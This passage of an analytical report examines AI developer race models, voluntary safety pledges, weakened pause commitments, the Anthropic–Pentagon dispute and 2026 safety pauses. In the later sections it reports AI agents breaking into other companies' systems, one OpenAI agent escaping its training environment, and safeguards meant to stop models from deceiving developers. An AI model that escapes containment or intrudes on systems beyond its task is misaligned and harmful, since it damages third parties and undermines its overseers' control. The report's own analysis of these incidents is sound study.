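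Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually make disaster more likely, as does more knowledge of capabilities. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance rises to 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams reduces the risk from 67 to 42 per cent.

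These percentages don't estimate the real danger, because the model has a single winner, whereas developers sell competing products side by side and can change their policies from month to month. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A precaution that speeds a team up would help the careful team win.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a more recent model, in which two firms can adjust their speed as they go. When the danger is moderate, both racing and pacing can be stable, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Pacing means that firms which are level with each other pause when their capabilities get somewhat ahead of what is safe. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as quickly as capabilities can. Two firms that would both prefer to slow down could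 therefore keep racing because neither trusts the other to do the same.

Secrecy may instead reduce safety once firms can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, ignorance helps because a leader that can't see a close rival doesn't cut its safety in response. But a firm that wants to slow down only if its rival does must be able to check whether the rival has slowed. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

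*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to race into three parts: developers prefer earlier rewards, other people bear some of the risk, and each developer wants to beat the others. An agreement between rivals mainly addresses the third. Because of the first two, a company without competitors might still move faster than the public would like.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers expected safer play when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent, but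 they found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind had the same effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI developer may be risking other people's lives.

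### Amodei's case for a race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He reports a similar effect, less often, among customers and the media.

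In the earlier model of approval, this raises L, the value of announcing a policy. The effect could be large where a few hundred researchers can choose among employers. A rival that loses three of them over its safety policy has a business reason to change the policy, even if its managers think it was fine.

TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described the same strategy in 2024, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies similar to Anthropic's safety framework after it appeared. That fits Amodei's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies expected governments to ask for such policies. Amodei gives no figures for how often recruits changed a rival's practice, and he has an obvious interest in believing they do.

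Recruits may also exaggerate how much X matters to them, and the rival would then overestimate its importance. Someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, even if they came for the salary or the research. The rival's mistake does no harm if X is useful, but it could just as easily spread a practice that only sounds responsible. Recruits can rarely see inside a company before they join, so a rival might win them back by copying only the announcement.

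A more serious objection is that the race to the top may be inseparable from the race to build more powerful models. Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He adds that a company can have some influence without leading, which weakens the argument for staying at the front. If even the most careful developer's standards are too low, its rivals could copy all of them and still be unsafe.

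Customers could reinforce the effect if they punished careless developers. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but one that ignores safety earns nothing if people find out. If cutting corners makes a developer 50 per cent faster than a careful rival, its share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Leaving aside the money saved on precautions, it gains only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. But customers who depend on the faster model might keep buying it, and exposure would then cost the developer much less.

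### Five predictions

The mechanisms in the earlier cases and the race models suggest five predictions about AI developers. Most were made with the outcome at least partly known, so they deserve less credit than real forecasts.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that help the product spread without outside pressure | Developers generally leave out measures that clearly improve the product until somebody forces them to act | Known for human feedback, open for newer methods of monitoring agents |
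| Developers weaken costly promises when rivals advance | They usually keep such promises when rivals catch up, or weaken them just as often when far ahead | Many changes known, their causes disputed |
| Closer scrutiny of costly promises brings withdrawal as well as compliance | Scrutiny increases and developers only comply, or only withdraw | Partly known, open for the new laws |
| Developers accept audits but narrow them where they touch trade secrets | They refuse audits, or give auditors lasting access to commercially sensitive methods on the same terms as employees | Acceptance known, lasting terms open |
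| Incidents that hurt the developer bring lasting containment measures | The measures lapse within two years although the danger remains, or incidents that hurt only outsiders have equally lasting effects | Open |

The prediction about useful measures would be circular if "useful" simply meant whatever developers adopted. Bell's theory had a similar problem with the word "interest". Someone has to measure the benefit first, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they published people's preferences before most of the industry had adopted their method. Evidence that expensive measures with no commercial benefit spread as quickly as useful ones would also count against the prediction.

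A developer should be more likely to withdraw a promise that slows it down when a competitor advances, because keeping the promise then harms the developer more, while withdrawing it may do no more harm than before. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not kept a 2023 promise to specify tests for its next risk level before reaching the current one. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. This case alone can't show whether competition caused the change. Better evidence would be a developer that weakened its promises soon after losing its lead and strengthened them after regaining it.

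The earlier model of approval predicts that developers that need the trust of governments or cautious corporate customers will be the most likely to comply. New laws complicate this prediction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer under these laws can't easily withdraw its framework, but it can reduce its legal risk by making the promises vaguer.

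The European Union's Code of Practice leaves less room for this. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code commits developers to defining at least one level of risk that current models have not reached and estimating when their models might pass it. If scrutiny encourages withdrawal, promises that go beyond these legal minimums should become rarer or less specific. California's law took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to tell whether this has happened.

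The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is an encouraging precedent for audits, but its members, unlike AI developers, rarely competed for customers. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent auditors an exciting idea (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*), and Amodei writes in his essay that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. These outside assessors are supposed to have access close to an employee's. A developer could limit the arrangement by withholding its training methods or deciding what the evaluators may publish.

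Some restrictions on access would have a good safety reason. Every additional person who can copy the weights makes theft easier, so refusing that access is weak evidence that a developer is protecting trade secrets. Stronger evidence would be a developer letting evaluators see the results of safety tests but not the training methods that explain them, even on a secure computer inside the company.

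The prediction about incidents follows from the employer's decision about machine guards. A developer that loses money or customers because of an accident learns that the next one could be expensive too. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today, Brockman later said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. That effort was temporary, and the prediction concerns the controls it left in place, which may well cost more as agents become faster and customers want to give them more freedom.

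Hugging Face was the direct victim, so the incident hurt OpenAI mainly through investigations, lost work and damage to its reputation. A clearer test would compare it with an incident that harmed outsiders who never found out which developer was responsible. That developer might never face consequences, like the employer of the miner whose lungs failed twenty years later. But researchers can make the comparison only if somebody eventually discloses the second incident.

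## Which safety pledges AI developers have kept, weakened or dropped

Outsiders judge whether AI developers keep their safety pledges mostly from what the developers publish about themselves. Researchers have used this material to score the companies, but a low score can mean either that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Changes to the promises are easier to check, because several companies have published successive versions of their policies.

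### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following July. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), guard unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

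In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately looked for answers in the company's publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company scored a point for a question only if it had published evidence that it met that part of the commitments.

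The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74 per cent on average, and the other ten companies scored 41 per cent. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But some of the other signatories hardly developed models, so parts of the commitments made little sense for them. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed, so the study can't show whether the commitments changed what they did.

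The scores varied even more by type of pledge.

| Type of pledge | Average score | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Companies without such models got full marks; the eight that had them averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | Publishing the information is itself the pledge |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording is very vague |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Every company got a point for joining the same consortium |
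| Red-teaming | 35% | A company may test its models without publishing the details |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the part about public understanding of AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Companies have a reason to advertise these |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Companies may keep their defences secret |

### Whether companies kept the pledges that served them

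On the published evidence, developers kept their promise to secure model weights less well than any other, although they have their own commercial reasons to keep it. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft two of the three available points each, and most companies none. They report two averages because they give Palantir, a data-analysis company, no points in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

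This is weak evidence that the companies neglected security. They had not promised to publish their defences, and a detailed description could help a thief. Meta also got no points, but it lets anyone download its main models, so it has much less to protect. Still, the need for secrecy can't justify publishing nothing, since for each of the three points, at least one company published enough to earn it. The Future of Life Institute left the protection of weights out of its own index because companies so rarely disclose it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers kept this pledge better than their other pledges.

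Two other pledges offer a fairer test, because secrecy cannot easily explain a low score on either. One was to reward outsiders who report flaws in the companies' AI systems. This helps a company fix its product, and a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Yet the average score was 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. Perhaps managers worried more about the embarrassment of published flaws than about the flaws themselves, or thought their own staff would find any flaws. Either way, the result counts against the idea that companies reliably adopt whatever would improve their products.

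By contrast, companies did keep the part of the public reporting pledge that helped them sell their models. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also a way of advertising them, but only five reported safety evaluations. The pledge required both, so a company that left out either one had not kept it.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The companies' safety frameworks also offer some evidence that self-interest plays a role. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them in December 2025, the highest score for security measures was 74 per cent. No company scored above 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse. For measures against loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, the highest score was 30 per cent and the median was 6 per cent.

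The best frameworks were therefore most specific about protecting the developer's property. But computer security is also a mature field, while researchers are still working out how to prove that a capable model won't escape control. Amazon, which scored the 74 per cent, is a large seller of cloud computing and probably had descriptions of its security ready for customers. xAI and Naver scored zero on security, so the risk of having a valuable product stolen did not lead every company to write down how it would prevent theft.

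Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria came from much older industries. AI companies' existing promises are a more informative benchmark. A company that copied the best provision on each point from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

METR counted eight frameworks that set conditions for halting development, but few of these are firm promises. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than half marks for its policy on halting. xAI says in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide what is justifiable. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise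 might never apply if a rival's model could already enable the same catastrophe.

The frameworks also differ in who makes the decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A promise to pause is less reliable when the people who judge whether a pause is necessary are also those who would lose most from a delay.

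The scores cover what companies wrote, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, contained no such thresholds. The draft did not commit xAI to the thresholds, and the company may have had other reasons for the change, but the sequence is what one would expect if it found them inconvenient.

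Some companies that promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework never did so. Stelling and colleagues name six, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Neither of these two had published one when the Future of Life Institute examined them in 2026. This is one of the few kinds of broken promise that outsiders can confirm, because the companies had promised to publish something.

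### Grades and reversals in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covered behaviour as well as written policies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

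The grades depend heavily on the judgement of the experts, who decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute kept their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever controls they need. That may be a fair objection to some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised.

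Changes in the grades since the previous edition are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and Meta rose from D to D+, but the institute had meanwhile added an expert and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Stelling and colleagues, who looked only at frameworks, put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas the institute put it well below.

The finding about weakened pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the texts. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified dangers. Some made their promises depend on what competitors do. These are the four highest-ranked companies in the index, so the changes were not confined to companies with little interest in safety.

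The same four companies had also banned military uses of their models, but they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Armies are large customers, so the bans had begun to cost the companies significant revenue. Anthropic kept narrower limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know how the military had used its model. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. If he was right, Anthropic had kept its promise, but the promise did not cover the harm that most people would have wanted it to prevent.

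### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, as biologists do with laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required certain safeguards at each level. If its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training more powerful ones. The policy allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

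Anthropic later broadened its policy to allow for the conduct of any rival developer, not only a rogue state. The May 2025 version still committed Anthropic to pausing training. But if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", as Stelling and colleagues quote it. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger.

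Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

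Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also said that a single company could hardly meet some of the strictest requirements in its old policy, such as protecting its model weights against the most capable governments.

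The expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute accused the leading companies of shifting their safety standards, and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies had abandoned the principle that a system's safeguards should match its capabilities and now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Chris Painter of METR was more sympathetic, telling TIME that the methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

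Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team with a small lead loses to a less careful one if it insists on complete safety. If pausing would only have sent Anthropic's customers to such a rival, the critics are asking it to give up a lot for little benefit.

But this argument was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and everyone knew that rivals might not pause. By 2026 the models were closer to the dangerous capabilities, so keeping the promise was more likely to require a sacrifice. A promise gives outsiders little protection if the company withdraws it as it becomes hard to keep, even if the reasons for withdrawing it are good.

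The old pledge might also have influenced rivals and governments because it did not depend on what they did. A company makes the danger easier to believe in when it says it will stop whatever others do. If it says it will stop only when it is comfortably ahead, outsiders are left to wonder whether it will ever consider itself far enough ahead. But an unconditional promise has no such influence if nobody believes it, and Anthropic may have judged it better to admit what it would really do.

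A developer may continue a practice after dropping its pledge to follow it. Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed training a model over safety concerns, although its own policy no longer imposed a general duty to do so.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added a similar provision to its own framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

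These conditions make the clause stricter than it sounds, and OpenAI must acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders should learn of it. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions have been met. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

Suppose a company's filters stop 95 of every 100 requests for help with a serious cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50. If the first company lowers its figure to 60, it is still the more careful of the two. The change will help some attackers who know only its model or who fail with the rival's, but the company can argue that attackers would have used the rival's model anyway. A third company can then point to two weak rivals. Each reduction seems to add little risk because each company compares it with the risk that its rivals have already created.

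The clause has a reasonable purpose. If criminals can already get everything they need from a rival's model, strict filters may mainly inconvenience legitimate users. A company might need to loosen its restrictions so that defenders can use a model as good as the attackers'. But a company under commercial pressure will find this argument attractive whether or not it is true.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

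In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a first for any of its launches. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are intended to stop a model from deceiving its developers or undermining their controls.

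The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these measures for any model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also act independently over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this.

OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm. However, a company that interprets its own rules after a release has an obvious interest in reading them in its favour. Even if OpenAI followed its framework as it understood it, outsiders could not have known from the text what it would do. Stelling and colleagues found this problem throughout the frameworks, and here it mattered legally, because a month earlier California had begun requiring large developers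 to follow the frameworks they publish.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to write their pledges differently. OpenAI could avoid a similar accusation by stating exactly when each safeguard applies, or by promising less.

### Promises that depend on everyone else

By mid-2026 the leading companies were talking about pausing together instead of alone. Within a few days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, these statements would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all agreed to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who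 would decide.

A promise to pause if rivals do the same requires nothing of a company until those rivals agree. It could still help if mistrust is all that keeps two firms racing, because a public statement from each that it would stop if the other did is a first step towards an agreement. But without a defined trigger for the pause or a way to check compliance, a company can support a pause indefinitely while working as fast as it can.

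President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The 2023 commitments had no monitoring, so an auditor would be an improvement, especially if outsiders could read the findings.

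The accord is voluntary, so no court can make a company carry it out. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Its deadlines, made public on 3 December, are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will meet them. A company that lied to customers about its compliance might break the ordinary law against deceptive business practices, but one that openly withdrew would probably face only criticism or government displeasure. The accord therefore resembles Responsible Care more than the nuclear industry's arrangement, in which a regulator could close a plant.

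### What the law now requires

State and European laws have made parts of the companies' own policies enforceable. California's SB 53 requires a framework that also covers the use of models inside the company, and each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine is also small beside the billions that a frontier model can cost, so damage to a company's reputation may matter more. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the other state laws that are in force or due to take effect. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose risks to society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

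### How the five predictions fare

Evidence for the prediction that useful measures spread without outside pressure is mixed. Every company in Wang and colleagues' study reported its models' capabilities, but half had no qualifying rewards for reporting flaws. The low scores for securing model weights can't settle the question, because they measure what companies disclose rather than how well they protect the weights. A count of companies that have had weights stolen would be better evidence, though companies have reasons to hide thefts too.

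Developers have clearly weakened burdensome promises, which fits the second prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI both name rivals' behaviour as a reason for lowering their requirements, but it is less certain that competition caused the changes. Anthropic removed its pledge when it was among the leading developers, not after falling far behind, and a company that wanted to escape such a promise for another reason could also blame its rivals. The prediction would have stronger support if companies restored their pledges after gaining a lead, but none of the four has yet done so.

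The third prediction was that scrutiny would make some companies withdraw promises and others comply. Both happened, sometimes at the same company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, but the first four had weakened their promises to pause. This pattern fits the earlier model of approval, in which a company complies when a practice is a small burden and withdraws when it is a large one. But competition could have produced the same withdrawals without any scrutiny. In a smaller sign of withdrawal, xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026, although it had done so for earlier editions.

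The frameworks support the prediction that companies will accept audits but limit them. Anthropic's May 2025 version provided for an outside review about once a year, covering only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had held the right meetings and written the right reports without checking whether its safeguards worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. These limits protect companies from embarrassment as well as from the loss of trade secrets, so they don't show that companies limit audits mainly to keep their methods secret. The embedded evaluators who have since begun work at Anthropic will provide a better test.

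The record of pledges provides almost no evidence about the last prediction, that incidents which hurt a developer lead to lasting controls. Testing it requires knowing what developers did after their agents caused harm and whether any controls they added outlasted the publicity.

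## Costly safety measures AI developers have taken

In 2026 Anthropic lost its business with the Pentagon because it would not lift two limits on how the military could use its models. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work on new models and promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. These cases are the hardest to reconcile with the view that developers adopt safety measures only when it suits their business, because in each one the company seems to have lost money, time or secrecy.

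### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to run its models on the government's classified networks and held a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

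In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later told an appeals court that it had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day Hegseth and President Trump announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

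Anthropic has said that the blacklisting cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic is suing the government, so it has a reason to give a high estimate, but its losses probably far exceeded the $200 million contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that that description did not fit a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

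The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

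The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The ruling also makes such limits riskier for other developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

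Recruitment is a better operational explanation for Anthropic's refusal than fear of regulation or a coming share sale. If many researchers joined Anthropic for its responsible practices, as Amodei says, some might have left had it given in, and losing them could have hurt more than losing the contract. The limits also protected Anthropic from the disgrace of a Claude-guided weapon killing the wrong people. Nobody has measured either benefit. Fear of regulation can't explain the refusal, because the refusal provoked the government, and a company about to look for investors would normally want to keep a large customer.

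The best evidence that Anthropic acted on principle is that it kept both limits after they became very expensive. No law required it to, and its customer wanted them removed. By March it had refused in public, so backing down would have damaged its reputation, but that doesn't explain why it refused in the first place. Its willingness to drop all the other restrictions suggests that it weighed each one against the consequences of keeping it and found two that it would not give up. This still counts as principled adoption, though of a narrow kind.

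### Pauses and delays after the summer's incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That September, one of OpenAI's agents also escaped the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", a phrase quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't check how large that cost was. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

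Fear of another incident explains both decisions fairly well. An agent that escapes during training might attack somebody, and OpenAI was already facing investigations over the break-in at Hugging Face. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at the time. Investors would not have welcomed a second break-in. Some of the researchers who objected may have acted on principle, but the managers who agreed with them had enough business reasons to do so.

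Incidents don't always lead to an announced pause. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic. Google may have tightened its controls without announcing it.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, with more than a hundred to follow. It also held back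 the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

A six-week release delay can take up most of a frontier model's time in the lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that a model led its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. If the next Claude would have led for seven weeks before a rival's model overtook it, a six-week delay would leave it only one week in the lead, assuming the rival kept to its schedule.

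The cost may be smaller, because starting pretraining later doesn't necessarily delay the release by as much. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time. Epoch's index also measures capability rather than sales, and many customers don't switch supplier whenever another model takes the lead. Anthropic had just released two new models on 9 November, which it could sell in the meantime. When critics pointed to its steady releases, Anthropic's Dianne Penn replied that it had "called for pacing, not pausing".

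Anthropic probably lost more ground through an earlier delay. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 because it judged the model, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, too dangerous to release. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but four months is more than twice the typical time at the top of Epoch's index.

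Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. One hostile comment on social media accused the company of missing its schedule and calling the delay restraint. There is some evidence against that. On 26 October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, the legal document for its share sale. A false statement there could have brought legal penalties, so even the blogger believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way.

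The delay was also partly in Anthropic's own interest, since the reason given in the prospectus was to protect the weights from theft.

The share sale doesn't explain the delay well. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and Amodei's essay came eleven days later, too late to attract those buyers. The earlier disclosure appeared among the risks, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

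Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. However, an incident at another company had influenced his thinking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted every frontier developer to behave as if the attack had happened to it. American nuclear utilities reasoned similarly after Three Mile Island. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models, which gave it further reason to fear another incident.

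Anthropic's other new rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The rule should be a small sacrifice, because researchers can keep using the previous model and go without only the new one's extra help for two weeks. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches found no mention in the essay of outside checks.

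The 14-day wait may matter more as a model for legislation, since Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Both measures should also appeal to recruits who worry about AI. Together, these self-interested reasons could explain the 14-day wait and much of the six-week delay. They are a weaker explanation for holding Mythos back, which mainly protected outsiders from cyberattacks, though a disaster caused by Mythos would have hurt Anthropic too.

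### Embedded evaluators, promised and granted

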